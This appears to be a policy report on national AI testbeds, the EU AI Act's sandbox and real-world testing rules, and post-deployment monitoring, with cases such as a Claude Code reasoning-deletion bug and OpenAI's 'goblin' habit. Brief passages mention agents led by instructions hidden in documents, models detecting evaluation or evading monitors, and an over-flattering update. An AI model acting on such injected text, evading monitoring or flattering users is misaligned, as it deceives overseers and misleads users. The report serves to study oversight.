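# National AI testbeds as places to observe AI services in real use and detect unforeseen behaviour

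## What an AI testbed is and why real use is observed

An AI testbed is a shared facility or programme, with equipment, data and staff, for trying out and measuring AI systems. Governments are setting up national testbeds, many of them to examine products before release. But some problems appear only once people use a product for their own purposes. A testbed can be used to observe these problems if it records real use and someone examines the records for problems that nobody specified in advance.

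In the spring of 2026, users of Claude Code, a programming assistant made by the AI company Anthropic, complained that it had become forgetful and repetitive. On 14 April, Nolan (2026) reported on the complaints about Claude's performance in the article *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash*. Nine days later, Anthropic published *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, which attributed the trouble to three separate changes to the product.

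One of the changes, made on 26 March, was meant to make it cheaper and faster to resume an old session. Claude's reasoning normally stays in the conversation history, so at each turn the model has a record of why it made its earlier edits. The new code was supposed to delete old reasoning once, when a user returned after more than an hour away. Because of a bug, it kept deleting reasoning at every later turn, so the model continued working with less and less record of its reasons. The code had passed human and automated reviews, unit tests, end-to-end tests and trial use by Anthropic's staff. Even after users complained, the company could not at first reproduce the fault, and it needed more than a week to confirm the cause.

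The other two changes had also looked safe. Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning after internal tests showed only a slight loss of quality, then reversed this when users objected. It also added an instruction to keep answers short, after weeks of testing without a bad result. Broader evaluations later showed a 3% drop on one measure, and the company withdrew the instruction.

Better tests might have caught some of these problems. Besides running the broader evaluations, Anthropic gave a newer model, Opus 4.7, the faulty code and the related code it needed for context, and the model found the bug. But Anthropic ran both checks after users had complained, when it knew roughly where to look. The company is also the only source for what caused the problems, since the press coverage confirms only the complaints.

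### Model, system and service

Claude Code misbehaved while the underlying model stayed the same, and customers who used that model directly through Anthropic's programming interface noticed nothing. Describing such a case requires distinguishing a model from a system. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) proposes that a model consists of trained parameters, which are the numbers adjusted during training, and an architecture, which is the arrangement of computations that uses them. A system is the model plus other components, including an interface. The European Union's AI Act relies on the same distinction. A recital reproduced in *AI Act Documents* says that a model becomes a system only when further components, such as a user interface, are added.

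Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications and Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry define an AI service in their *AI Guidelines for Business* (2026) to include human monitoring and communication with the people concerned, as well as the technology. An AI service is therefore the AI system as people use it, including the model, its interface, tools, data sources and filters, and the organisation that runs it, so a testbed that receives only the model cannot observe the service.

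### Testbeds, sandboxes, trials and monitoring

Many testbeds receive only the model. NITRD, the US government's programme for coordinating federal research on information technology, describes testbeds as environments that support developing AI applications, creating benchmarks and checking results, none of which requires members of the public. NIST (2026), the US standards institute, set out a programme in July in which developers volunteer their models for testing on unseen data. Keeping the test material secret prevents it from entering the models' training data, which makes the scores more trustworthy but provides no information about what happens when people use a product.

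A regulatory sandbox is a scheme in which a regulator lets a firm develop or try a product under supervision. The European Commission's *Article 3*, which lists the AI Act's definitions, defines the sandbox as running for a limited time under a plan agreed between the firm and the authority. Under *Chapter VI Measures in Support of Innovation*, a firm that keeps to the plan and follows the authority's guidance in good faith faces no administrative fines for infringing the Act, but it remains liable for damage to third parties. The sandbox may include testing with real people but doesn't have to.

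A live trial is a time-limited deployment to real customers, patients or staff under a regulator's supervision. The nearest term in the AI Act is "testing in real-world conditions", which means temporary testing outside a laboratory or simulation. The presence of real people changes the law that applies, because the Act exempts testing before release but not testing in real-world conditions, according to the text in AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies.

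Post-deployment monitoring is the broadest of these terms. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) uses it for any type of measurement made once a system is at least partly in operation. The AI Act's "post-market monitoring" is narrower and covers only what a system's provider does to collect and review experience of its use.

| | Who takes part | Are real people affected? | Who sees the data | When |
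|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI testbed | Developers and facility staff, sometimes test users | Usually not | The facility and the developer | Mostly before release |
| Regulatory sandbox | A firm and a regulator | Only if the plan includes real-world testing | The firm and the regulator | Usually before release, for a limited time |
| Live trial | A firm, a regulator and real customers, patients or staff | Yes | The firm, which reports to the regulator | Before full release, for a limited time |
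| Post-deployment monitoring | The provider, organisations that use the service, and its users | Yes | Mostly the provider | After release, with no fixed end |

Actual programmes blur these rows. A testbed may recruit users, and a sandbox may contain a live trial.

### Why tests before release miss things

A language model can answer the same question differently each time because it generates text by randomly sampling words, based in part on their probabilities, as OpenAI's *Unexpected responses from ChatGPT* (2024) explains. A test therefore examines a few of a very large range of possible answers, and a pass shows only that those few were acceptable. After release, this variation also gives every service a background level of complaints, which can make a new fault hard to notice. When infrastructure bugs began to degrade Claude's answers in August 2025, the first reports were hard to tell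 from normal variation in feedback, according to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*. The company opened an investigation late in the month, once the reports had become more frequent and persistent.

Testers also write tests for the uses they can imagine. The Claude Code bug appeared only when a user returned to a session after more than an hour away, which is ordinary for a programmer but unlikely in a test script. Sheahan (2026) argues in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, an OpenAI article, that such "unknown unknowns" inevitably arise once models are exposed to the full range of real use, however extensive the earlier tests.

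Unforeseen behaviour can also come from the components around the model. In February 2024 ChatGPT produced nonsensical text because low-level routines gave incorrect results on certain configurations of graphics processors. Rao and colleagues list servers, processors, tools and classifiers among the components that can interact with a model and with its users. At a 2022 workshop for the US Air Force, summarised in the National Academies' *Testing, Evaluating, and Assessing Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Systems Under Operational Conditions* (2023), the defence official Jane Pinelis described four steps of testing. Testers run the model alone on reserved data, connect it to an existing system, add a human operator, and finally test the whole system in operation. She considered the last step the hardest, particularly for autonomous systems, and acknowledged that one cannot test for everything.

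Even a complete test would become outdated, because people find new uses for a service and the service itself changes. After withdrawing an over-flattering ChatGPT update that had done well in its evaluations, OpenAI recognised in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that people relied on the product for deeply personal advice far more than they had a year earlier. All three Claude Code faults entered the product when it was already on sale, so a single test before launch could not have found them. Some models can also detect that they are being evaluated, so they may behave differently in real use.

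### What turns a testbed into an observation site

To find problems of this kind, a testbed needs real users, a record of ordinary use, someone who searches for problems not listed in advance, a basis for comparison, the power to stop the service, and a way to get findings to people who can act on them. OpenAI's investigation of an odd verbal habit shows how several of these depend on one another.

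After OpenAI launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that ChatGPT had become oddly overfamiliar. Staff began checking its answers for verbal tics, and included "goblin" and "gremlin" at the request of a safety researcher who had seen the words a few times. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch and use of "gremlin" by 52%. The increase did not seem alarming, but the habit returned more strongly a few models later. Staff then compared different parts of ChatGPT's traffic and found that answers in an optional "Nerdy" personality made up 2.5% of all responses but contained 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin", about 78 times as many per response as in other answers. This suggested that the habit came from the personality's training, where a reward signal had tended to score answers with creature words above answers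 without them.

The same method would work for a more harmful habit than the goblins. It needed stored conversations from before and after the launch, so someone has to arrange the storage in advance. At the Air Force workshop, Chad Bieber, another defence official, warned that testers cannot add measuring instruments to an AI system after the fact, because doing so might change how the software operates. Records of ordinary use also contain personal data, so the EU's rules involve data protection authorities in any sandbox that processes such data.

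The records would have been of little use without a comparison, because nobody knows how many goblins there should be. Workshop participants had the same difficulty deciding when a military system is good enough, and they left the question unresolved. Dave Coppler, of an Air Force test squadron, recalled measuring new equipment against what the service already had. There was no clean before-and-after comparison for Claude Code, because its three changes reached different groups of users on different dates. Together, the changes looked like a broad, inconsistent decline.

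A live trial may have users, records and a baseline and still miss unforeseen behaviour if its staff look only for what the plan lists. Under the AI Act, testing in real-world conditions serves to gather data and to verify that a system conforms to the Act when used for its intended purpose. A firm could meet that standard without looking for unforeseen behaviour. Sheahan describes a more open search, in which a reasoning model, one that works through a problem before it answers, examines how users respond and infers what went wrong. This approach depends on users reacting, so faults that they enjoy are harder to catch. For example, the few users who tried the over-flattering ChatGPT update before its launch seemed to like it.

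To count as real users, people must use the service for their own purposes and for long enough to fall into their usual habits. A volunteer doing a set task in a one-hour session could not have encountered the Claude Code bug, which appeared only after a user had been away for an hour.

The company usually has the power to act on a finding. Anthropic and OpenAI could reverse their own changes within days of deciding to. An outside observer needs legal authority or an agreement to do the same. In an EU sandbox, for example, national authorities can temporarily or permanently suspend testing if no effective mitigation is possible.

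The channels for sharing findings are more limited. When a sandbox project ends, the authority writes an exit report on the results and lessons. The European Commission may read it only if the firm agrees, and it may be published only if both the firm and the authority agree. Annual reports on each sandbox must cover incidents and lessons, and authorities must publish at least an abstract of each one. Outside the sandbox, the Act's "serious incident" category covers harms such as death, serious damage to health or property, and breaches of fundamental-rights law. A forgetful programming assistant falls well below that threshold. Findings can also arrive too late to correct the next model. GPT-5.5 was already in training when OpenAI found the source of the goblin habit, so it had the habit too.

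Companies that run popular services already have most of these six things. A public testbed has to obtain users, records and authority from others, by contract or by law. In return, it can provide an account of a failure from someone other than the company responsible, and it can compare services whose makers do not share their records.

Several kinds of evidence bear on whether public programmes can do this. Official designs show what a programme has the means and permission to observe, but not whether it succeeds. Surveys of practitioners list the failures that people who run AI services meet and the ones they believe they are missing, without measuring how common either is. Statistical theory gives estimates of how much use it takes before a rare problem is likely to appear even once. In field tests, researchers record recruited people carrying out realistic tasks, which links a behaviour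 to a known person and purpose, but only on a small scale. Live trials under a regulator add real consequences and test whether a supervisor learns of a problem in time to intervene. Records of services in open use document actual discoveries, mostly as described by the companies concerned. Finally, the history of what happened after a discovery shows whether anyone changed the service, the tests or the rules because of it.

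## What national testbeds are designed to observe

In July 2026, Japan's government committed to building AI testbeds as part of the second edition of the national strategy that its AI law requires. Prime Minister Takaichi presented the draft on 10 July (Prime Minister's Office, *人工知能戦略本部*, 2026), and the Cabinet approved it four days later, according to MLex's *Japan adopts second AI Basic Plan, targets agentic AI and sovereignty* (2026). In the adopted text, the Cabinet Office's *Japan's Second Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (2026), the government promises "evaluation platforms and testbeds for objectively evaluating AI performance and trustworthiness".

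The line assigns the work to the Cabinet Office and three ministries, but gives no budget, opening date or indication of whether the public will take part. It appears among measures to strengthen Japan's AI industry, alongside new datasets and better conditions for researchers, while the plan covers AI risks in a separate section on governance. The testbeds therefore look like a service for developers who want to show that their products are good. Such a service can rely entirely on measures chosen in advance.

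The Japanese government could already observe real use in GENAI, a generative AI environment it operates for civil servants. The Cabinet Office's draft plan, *人工知能基本計画（案）*, describes a campaign to get 180,000 of them using AI. As both employer and operator, the government could keep records, compare departments and switch off a faulty feature. The draft sets out ministries' plans for GENAI, which are to introduce AI agents, use more Japanese models, write rules for agents and release the software to local governments, but it doesn't link GENAI to the testbeds.

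Other measures in the draft could reveal failures in services in open use. The government will gather information on risk incidents at its AI headquarters, expand public advice desks for people harmed by AI, and help companies handle complaints. All of these depend on somebody recognising a problem and reporting it. The draft also mentions Japan's regulatory sandbox scheme, but as a way to attract AI companies to the country.

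### Japan's evaluation environment

Japan's most developed public testing tool is the "AI safety evaluation environment", free software that companies can run and modify themselves. Japan's AI Safety Institute, which the government founded in February 2024 to work out how to evaluate AI safety, released it in September 2025. AISI Japan's *AIセーフティ評価環境 検討タスクフォース 検討報告書 (2025年度版)* (2026), a task force report on improving the software, explains how it works.

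The software tests models or complete systems, such as chatbots, that take in and produce text. It automatically sends the system each question from a prepared set, and a second AI model compares the answer with a description of what an acceptable answer contains. A slide in AISI Japan's *事業実証WGの取組について* (2025) uses a request for bomb-making instructions as an example. The software then calculates the share of acceptable answers in categories such as harmful output, misinformation, fairness, privacy and security, all without human help.

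At its release, the software included 258 of these questions and a 92-item checklist for a human evaluator. The checklist covered matters that no chatbot answer can reveal, such as how the company operates the system and who is accountable for it. Companies can add questions from their own line of business. The institute sets no pass mark, because the level of safety a system needs depends on its use. It expects companies mainly to compare the same system before and after a change.

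That comparison is one of the six things an observation site needs. A company could rerun the questions after changing a filter or a model and see whether the scores had fallen. But the questions come from the software, not from users, so a fault shows up only if it affects one of the prepared answers. The Claude Code bug, which appeared after a user had left a session for over an hour, would not have affected a list of separate questions.

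The task force, whose members included NTT, NEC, Fujitsu, Preferred Networks and Microsoft, knew about this weakness. The members met monthly from October 2025 to March 2026, tried the software and exchanged criticisms. They warned in their report that a fixed set of questions may fail to assess risks its writers didn't anticipate, or attacks designed to get around it. Some members suggested having an AI model judge behaviour against general principles instead, and pointed to Anthropic's Constitutional AI, a method in which a model criticises and corrects its own answers according to written principles.

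A principle such as "do not encourage dependence" can cover a case that nobody has listed, so this proposal comes closer to a search for unforeseen behaviour. But a judge given only answers to artificial questions will miss behaviour that arises from the way people actually use a service. The task force classed the proposal as a medium- to long-term project.

Members also found it hard to decide how much of a system to test. Testing the model alone misses accidents caused by the documents a system retrieves or the permissions it has, but testing every component makes the work grow quickly. The companies wanted guidance on where they could reasonably stop.

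Even a well-tested system can change without its operator's knowledge. Many services combine another company's programming interface, an open-source model and a cloud service, which their suppliers can update at any time. The task force asked whether the software could help operators detect such updates, and this function is currently listed as a possible improvement. It would be valuable in an observation site because investigators could match a change in behaviour with a change in a component.

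To explain a test result later, the companies need the model version, prompts, data, settings and logs, as well as the reasons for their judgement. Storing and reviewing all this is expensive, so they had practical reasons to keep fewer records than an investigator would like. Members asked for clarity on which records they must keep and which are merely desirable. The choice of required records matters a great deal for unforeseen problems, because nobody can know beforehand which setting or log entry will explain one.

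Members said companies have little incentive to look for problems. Successful safety spending prevents accidents, but an accident that didn't happen is hard to present as a return on investment. While accidents remain rare, accepting some risk can seem more sensible than paying for an evaluation. Companies also tend not to share what they learn. Members wanted public bodies to provide a place for sharing information about incidents and attack methods, though they recognised that attackers might exploit it.

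A public testbed could address both difficulties by paying for observation and pooling the results. Free software that each company runs privately does neither. The task force only held discussions in its first year and left development to fiscal 2026 and later, so the report shows what companies want from the software, not whether a better version works.

### Japan's trials with businesses

The institute's closest approach to live services is a working group on trials with businesses, which it set up in March 2025. Its subgroups cover healthcare, robotics, data quality, and ways of checking that a system meets a standard. Companies lead much of the work. For example, Ubie heads the healthcare subgroup.

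Each trial follows the steps in the institute's October 2025 slides. Members choose a use of AI, identify the risks they expect, write test scenarios and prepare data. They then evaluate the system with the institute's software or in a simulated environment, and publish guidance for others in the field. Because members identify risks before the evaluation, the scenarios test for problems that somebody has already thought of. No step involves putting the system into ordinary use to see what else happens.

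The healthcare plans come nearest to doing so. In *ビジョンペーパー AI利活用促進に向けたAIセーフティ評価に関する事業実証* (2025), the vision paper of AISI Japan's working group, the healthcare subgroup proposes to study AI that drafts hospital discharge summaries, helps explain treatment to patients or gives consumers health information. At first it would cover only text-producing systems that do not count as medical devices. The risks it expects include invented facts, leaked personal data, biased output, and answers that vary when the input stays the same.

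The subgroup planned to develop a tool that records inputs and outputs together so that evaluators can compare them. It also planned a feasibility study using real data with several medical institutions and AI companies. Real hospital records would be a much harder test than invented ones, since they contain abbreviations, contradictions and gaps. But the subgroup would still need to follow doctors through their normal work to see how a tired doctor uses a draft summary at the end of a shift, or whether doctors stop checking drafts after a month of good ones.

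The working group reported its first year's results in March 2026. The slides (Nishimura, *主催者挨拶*) list evaluations of medical language models and use cases for a robot that carries goods in a café and a remotely operated mobile robot. The main products were guides and checklists. AISI Japan's *ヘルスケア領域におけるAIセーフティ評価観点ガイドの公開* describes the healthcare guide, which is written for companies with few specialists and lists what to check in each of five phases of an AI system's life.

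One lesson of that first year was that the kinds of risk depend on the field, the purpose and the person using the system, which is a good reason to watch services in their actual settings. The institute's response for the following year was to add use cases and trials, test newer technologies such as AI agents, and speed up work on third-party evaluation. An outside evaluator would make evaluation more independent, but could rely just as much on a prepared list as the company does.

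The robotics subgroup's work shows how much a prepared list can leave out. *ロボティクスSWG活動報告* (Nakabo, 2026), a report on that work, adds two types of harm to the familiar danger of a robot hitting someone. A robot that talks can upset people with inappropriate remarks or lead them to do something unsafe. Both harms depend on how people react, which makes them difficult to reproduce without people.

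AISI Japan nevertheless intends to evaluate AI-controlled robots largely in artificial scenes. In slides for the Cabinet Office, it proposes using generative AI to create many three-dimensional situations. In its example, a care robot pushes a wheelchair through a building with an escalator. The evaluators have a dataset of undesirable states, including a wheelchair falling from an escalator, and the robot learns to choose another route. They then try to show that the chance of the robot taking the wheelchair onto the escalator is below an acceptable level.

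Simulation lets the evaluators repeat a dangerous situation thousands of times without hurting anyone. It can also reveal unexpected routes to a harm already in the dataset. A harm missing from the dataset is much harder to find, because the evaluation has no description of it and the simulated people behave only as their designers or a model make them. For example, if passengers in a real building began trusting the robot to watch their children, the escalator scenes would not show it.

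According to the same slides, the institute has so far mainly been "making the ruler", with the actual measuring to follow, and will start building its evaluation environment in earnest from fiscal 2026. The vision paper places feedback from use in the field in the medium term and continuous evaluation, combined with auditing and operation, in the long term. Japan has thus described something like an observation site but has not set a date for it.

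### European testing facilities and sandboxes

The European Union separates providing test facilities from supervising tests. Its Testing and Experimentation Facilities, launched in 2023 with money from the European Commission and member states, serve farming and food, healthcare, manufacturing, and cities. A developer whose product already works in the laboratory can try it on a farm, in a hospital setting or on a factory line.

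A testbed site provides realistic conditions that a small company would struggle to arrange itself. For example, a company can test a weeding robot in mud and on uneven rows before anyone buys it. The test may also reveal unexpected behaviour by people, depending on who operates the robot and for how long. If the developer's own engineers operate it for a week, the test shows how the robot performs in a real field but not how farmers use it.

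Estonia's AI testbed also serves developers before their products reach the market. The government offers both legal and technical services there, which makes sense for a small company that has to find out whether its product works and which rules apply to it. Neither service requires the testbed to track the product once customers have it.

Under the AI Act, facilities of this sort complement regulatory sandboxes. Under Article 58, authorities must direct sandbox participants, where relevant, to pre-deployment services, including those offered by testing facilities. The authority running a sandbox is also supposed to help identify risks, especially to health, safety and fundamental rights, under Article 57.

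Article 59 allows a company in a sandbox to reuse personal data lawfully collected for another purpose, if it is developing a system that serves a substantial public interest in an area such as health, transport or energy. The company must show that anonymous or synthetic data would not be enough, and keep the personal data in a separate, protected environment. The processing must not lead to decisions affecting the people concerned, so Article 59 alone does not allow observation of the system in live use.

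The case for sandboxes is that both companies and authorities learn from them. Companies find out how an authority interprets the law before they commit to a design, and they can later use the exit report as evidence that their systems meet the Act's requirements. Small companies can generally take part free of charge. Officials get to see products that would otherwise reach them only after a complaint.

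A sandbox gives participants only limited legal protection. They still have to comply with the Act, and the exemption from fines covers other laws, such as data protection law, only where the authorities responsible for those laws took an active part in supervision and gave guidance on compliance. A company that discovers unforeseen behaviour therefore has a reason to tell its supervisor, because the supervisor's guidance shields it from fines. It also has reasons to keep quiet, because the supervisor can suspend the test and a written record may help an injured person who sues.

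National authorities could also differ in how closely they question companies. Companies could then choose the less demanding authority, and the authorities' reports would be hard to compare. To limit this, the Act has the Commission set common rules for sandboxes in implementing acts, which are detailed regulations made under an existing law. Common procedures for applying and reporting would help, but they wouldn't ensure that any authority has enough technically trained staff to notice a problem the company has missed.

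### A test in real-world conditions, step by step

Articles 60 and 61 of the AI Act regulate tests on real people outside a sandbox. As adopted in 2024, Article 60 applies to uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as recruitment, education, credit scoring and policing. For example, a company might want to work with an employer who is hiring to test software that ranks job applicants.

The company must first write a plan that covers the test's aims and methods, the places and people involved, the duration, and how the company will monitor what happens. The Act leaves the plan's detailed contents to another Commission implementing act. The monitoring section is the most important for finding unforeseen behaviour. A company could promise to check only the accuracy of the rankings, or it could also interview recruiters and read a sample of cases to look for anything odd. Article 60 does not itself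 require the broader search.

The company submits the plan to the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces product rules, in the country where the test will take place. If the authority doesn't reply within 30 days, the company may treat the test as approved, unless national law requires an explicit approval. An overloaded authority might therefore let a test begin without having studied the plan. The company must also register the test in an EU database. Only authorities and the Commission can see the entry unless the company agrees to make it public, so outside researchers may not know that the test exists.

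Article 61 requires the company to obtain applicants' informed consent before including them in the test. It must explain the purpose of the test, any inconvenience it might cause, how long it will last, and the applicants' right to refuse or leave. It must also tell them how to ask for the software's output to be reversed or ignored, and give them the test's registration number and a contact. The company dates and documents the consent and gives each applicant a copy.

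Consent is a problem when a test is meant to find unforeseen risks, because the company can describe the risks it expects and say that others may appear, but it cannot describe a risk that nobody has thought of. Medical trials have the same limit. Consent also affects who is observed, since people who distrust automated ranking are more likely to refuse. Those who agree may write their applications differently because they know about the software.

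Article 61 leaves the position of some affected people unclear. The Act requires consent from the "subjects" of a test, defined as the people who participate in it. If one job applicant refuses, a recruiter might read that application by hand while the software ranks everyone else. That ranking may still decide who gets the job. A plan that followed only consenting applicants would miss any unfair effect on the one who refused.

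Law enforcement is an exception, because asking for consent might make a test impossible. The police may then test without consent, provided that neither the test nor its outcome negatively affects the people involved and that their personal data are deleted afterwards. Those people cannot report a problem because they may not know about the test, so the police or the company has to find it.

During the test, qualified staff of the company and the employer must supervise the software. People who are vulnerable because of age or disability must have suitable protection. It must also be possible to reverse or disregard every prediction, recommendation and decision. In the recruitment example, the employer could ignore a ranking and reconsider an applicant, at least until another applicant has signed the contract. Other effects are harder to reverse. For example, a recruiter may find it difficult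 to forget a low score.

Reversibility makes it acceptable to expose people to a system with unknown faults, and it lets testers intervene in ways that most laboratory testbeds don't need. But companies will avoid uses where they cannot undo the result, including some where a service could do the most damage, so a successful test provides weaker evidence about those uses.

Applicants can withdraw at any time without giving a reason or being disadvantaged, and they can demand the immediate and permanent deletion of their personal data. This is an important right for people who never asked to help develop a product. However, it can hinder the investigation, since people who had a bad experience may be the most likely to leave, and deletion could remove the cases that would have revealed a fault. A company can reduce this loss by asking people why they are leaving, as long as answering is optional.

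The test may last six months, and the company can extend it by up to another six if it notifies the authority beforehand and explains why. That is long enough for recruiters to form habits and for some faults in updates to appear, but too short for slower effects, such as a gradual change in who applies to the employer. The observation ends with the test, even if the company goes on to sell the software.

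The company must report a serious incident to the authority, generally within 15 days of learning of it, or within 10 days if someone has died. It must fix the problem at once or suspend the test until it can, and otherwise end the test. It also needs a procedure for recalling the software quickly. The authority can demand information and make unannounced inspections, on site or remotely.

Unexpected behaviour gets less attention when it causes less harm. The company must notify the authority of the test's final outcomes, which could include an odd pattern in the rankings that did too little harm to count as a serious incident. But Article 60 does not require anyone to publish those outcomes, so another company could repeat the same mistake. Separate EU duties apply to products already on the market.

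These rules allow a company to build a good observation site, with real applicants, records, the means to intervene and an authority to inform. The company would have to add a comparison, perhaps with applications that recruiters handled in the usual way, and staff who look for problems the plan does not list. However, a company could also follow every rule and run only a brief check for predicted faults.

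### Testbeds in the United States

The US government's plans emphasise real settings more but give less detail on how to protect the people in them. *America's AI Action Plan*, which the White House published in July 2025, recommends that the Department of Energy and the National Science Foundation invest in testbeds for piloting AI systems in secure, real-world settings. Possible fields include farming, transport and healthcare. The stated purpose is to help researchers build prototypes and bring them to market.

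The same plan proposes regulatory sandboxes or centres of excellence where companies and researchers could quickly deploy and test AI tools if they committed to sharing their data and results openly. This condition goes further than the European arrangement, in which a company can keep its exit report from the public. If an agency enforced it, companies could learn from each other's unexpected failures. The condition might also discourage companies from joining, or encourage them to choose tests that are unlikely to embarrass them. The recommendation doesn't specify which data they would have to share, or how patients' and customers' private information would be handled.

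NIST's AI technology evaluation programme of July 2026 is much more limited in design. It grades volunteered models on withheld data. Because all the models are tested on the same data, their scores are easier to compare than results from separate company trials. A different NIST programme, ARIA, uses planned field tests to study people using AI systems.

The designs differ most in whether they involve real people and in what they require anyone to look for. The table compares them on the six features of an observation site.

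| Design | Real users | Record of ordinary use | Search for unlisted problems | Basis for comparison | Power to stop | Who receives the findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan's evaluation environment | No | No | No, uses prepared questions and checklists | The same system before and after a change | The company running the test | The company |
| Japan's trials with businesses | Not required; a healthcare study with real data was planned | Not part of the trial steps | No, members identify risks first | Scenarios and criteria for each field | Not specified | Companies in the field, through published guides |
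| EU testing facilities | Depends on the project | Depends on the project | Depends on the project | Tests at a shared site | Mainly the developer | Mainly the developer |
| EU test under Articles 60 and 61 | Yes, normally with consent | Possible for up to a year, except for deleted data | Allowed but not required | Left to the plan | The company and the authority | The authority |
| Testbeds and sandboxes in the US Action Plan | Possible in pilots | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | The public, if sandbox participants share results as proposed |
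| NIST's evaluation on withheld data | No | No | No, grades set tasks | The same data for every model | Not needed, as no service is running | Not a source of findings about live use |

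## What practitioners report going wrong after release

The official designs mostly leave each project to decide what to look for in real use. People who already run AI services can suggest where to start, because they have watched services fail after release. Rao and colleagues' March 2026 report for NIST is the broadest collection of their concerns.

They first drafted a set of categories from 23 papers on monitoring, partly with the help of three language models. They then held three online workshops in April and May 2025, one with 33 federal staff, one with 26 invited outside experts, and one with 157 people from NIST's AI Consortium. In all, about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies took part. Participants at the Consortium workshop proposed their own categories before they saw the draft, which gave them a chance to notice what it lacked.

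Two reviewers sorted the participants' statements by category and type of difficulty. The team then expanded the literature to 87 papers and sorted excerpts from it in the same way. Nobody recorded the workshops, so the published quotations come from notes and are nearly, but not exactly, word for word.

The literature review only included papers released by June 2025, but two other studies cover later experience. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 306 people who build AI agents, systems that use tools to carry out tasks in several steps. It focused on 86 agents in full or trial use and included interviews with 20 teams. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 94 sources on monitoring live systems, 57 of them from outside academic publishing.

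### Six categories of problems

Rao and colleagues give a question for each of their six categories. For each category, the table adds a matching kind of unforeseen behaviour and a signal that could reveal it.

| Category | Question | Unforeseen behaviour | Signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system continue to work as intended? | The service starts to fail at something it used to do well | Falling grades when experts check a regular sample of real answers |
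| Operations | Does it maintain consistent service across its infrastructure? | A server fault or restart makes the model seem worse | Differences in quality between servers or software versions |
| Human factors | Is it transparent to humans and high quality? | People trust, misread or use the service in ways its makers did not expect | Changes in how often people check, correct or abandon its answers |
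| Security | Is it secure against attacks and misuse? | Someone invents a new attack, or the model evades its monitors | Access to files or tools that the user's task does not explain |
| Compliance | Does it adhere to relevant regulations and directives? | Customers use the service for something the law or the provider forbids | Accounts with repeated requests for forbidden material |
| Large-scale impacts | Does it promote human flourishing? | Many people each suffer a small harm | Counts of similar cases from many organisations |

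Pan and colleagues found that an agent can stop working when a company upgrades to a newer model, even if that model is more capable. This happens because teams write their prompts and checks around how one model behaves, and the newer model behaves differently. Some teams therefore keep old models running alongside new ones.

The infrastructure bugs that degraded Claude's answers from August 2025 were an operational problem. Even routine maintenance can cause such problems. *Built to Remember, Shipped to Forget* (2026) examines whether restarts, replacements and shutdowns break agents that otherwise run correctly. For example, an agent that keeps its notes in temporary storage would lose them when the hosting platform replaced its container, the package of software in which it runs, and the platform's logs would show a normal replacement.

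OpenAI's over-flattering ChatGPT update of April 2025 belongs under human factors because it could mislead people who relied on ChatGPT for advice, even though the servers worked and the answers were fluent.

Rao and colleagues cite an August 2025 article in *The Hacker News* about attacks on AI agents that exposed cloud systems and internet-connected devices without the victim clicking on anything. An attacker can do this by hiding instructions in a document that an agent will read, so one sign of an attack is an agent opening files unrelated to its task. Attackers keep devising such methods after a service is released. In June, NIST (2026) published a mathematical proof in support of continuously monitoring and updating the security of AI systems. The proof extends the logic of Gödel's incompleteness theorems to AI.

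A model may also make security monitoring harder by behaving deceptively, which Rao and colleagues list as a barrier. Moving from a laboratory to real use would not remove that barrier if the model could recognise the monitors there too.

Microsoft described a compliance problem in February 2025, when it acted against a global criminal network abusing generative AI. Workshop participants said many organisations do not check for such violations, even though customers can adapt models to produce child sexual abuse material. In slides about the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms, McGregor also treats misuse as a security incident if a hosted model was supposed to refuse the request.

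Legal citations invented by AI show how a small fault can become widespread. In May 2025, Business Insider reported that they were a growing problem in court documents and that lawyers were responsible for many of the errors. A judge who finds one false citation may see only a careless lawyer, and the pattern appears when someone collects cases from many courts. Incident reports can miss this kind of harm. Paeth and colleagues, cited by Rao and colleagues, asked how a reporting system could capture harm that affects thousands of people but can't be observed in any one case.

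The court cases also fit more than one category. Models invented citations, which is a functionality problem, and lawyers failed to check them, which is a human-factors problem. Investigators who had only the models' answers could find the invented citations but would not know why they reached a judge.

### Drift and feedback loops

Drift is a change in a system's inputs or performance over time. It often causes what Naveed and colleagues call silent failures, in which the service stays online and returns answers in the right format, so alarms that track speed and error rates do not go off.

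An operator can look for drift by recording what people ask at launch and using a statistical test to compare it with what they ask later. A difference shows that the users or their circumstances have changed, but the service's answers may still be good. The operator therefore also has to grade a sample of recent answers, which requires knowing the correct ones. These are often late, expensive to produce or unavailable. In one of Pan and colleagues' case studies, the developers of an insurance agent learned of mistakes only through financial losses or delays in approving patients' treatment.

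Sometimes the correct answers change even though users keep asking the same questions. For example, if a tax chatbot's information is not updated after a change in the law, people may ask what they asked last year and get the same answers, which are now wrong. Comparing this year's questions with last year's would not reveal the error.

Some operators have nothing to compare these grades with. In Pan and colleagues' survey, 26% of deployed agents had no meaningful baseline, such as existing software or people doing the same work. Participants in the NIST workshops wanted agreed thresholds at which a decline would trigger a review. The checks may also need updating. *Why Does the LLM Stop Computing* (2026), a study of failures reported by users of open-source models, finds that the kinds of failure change as models mature and recommends tracking them over the long term.

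In a feedback loop, a service changes how people behave, and their new behaviour changes the evidence about the service. For example, a customer-support chatbot might handle billing disputes badly. Customers with disputes learn to telephone instead, so the chatbot receives fewer difficult questions and fewer complaints. Its average score rises, and the company may conclude that the chatbot has improved.

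One workshop participant said people were not thinking enough about these loops. Another asked how to document how users change their behaviour as they get used to a system. The chatbot's own records are not enough, because they leave out customers who stopped using it. An observation site would have to track those people by other means, such as the company's telephone records, or keep a comparison group that uses the old service. A public testbed could arrange this with a hospital or local council before a trial begins.

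### Over-reliance, flattery and unplanned uses

Over-reliance, which means accepting a system's output without enough checking, is especially serious because many companies depend on people to catch the system's mistakes. Of the 31 practitioners who told Pan and colleagues how they evaluated their deployed agents, 74% used human checking. Some of the interviewed teams had an AI model rate each answer, then sent experts the doubtful answers and a random sample of the rest.

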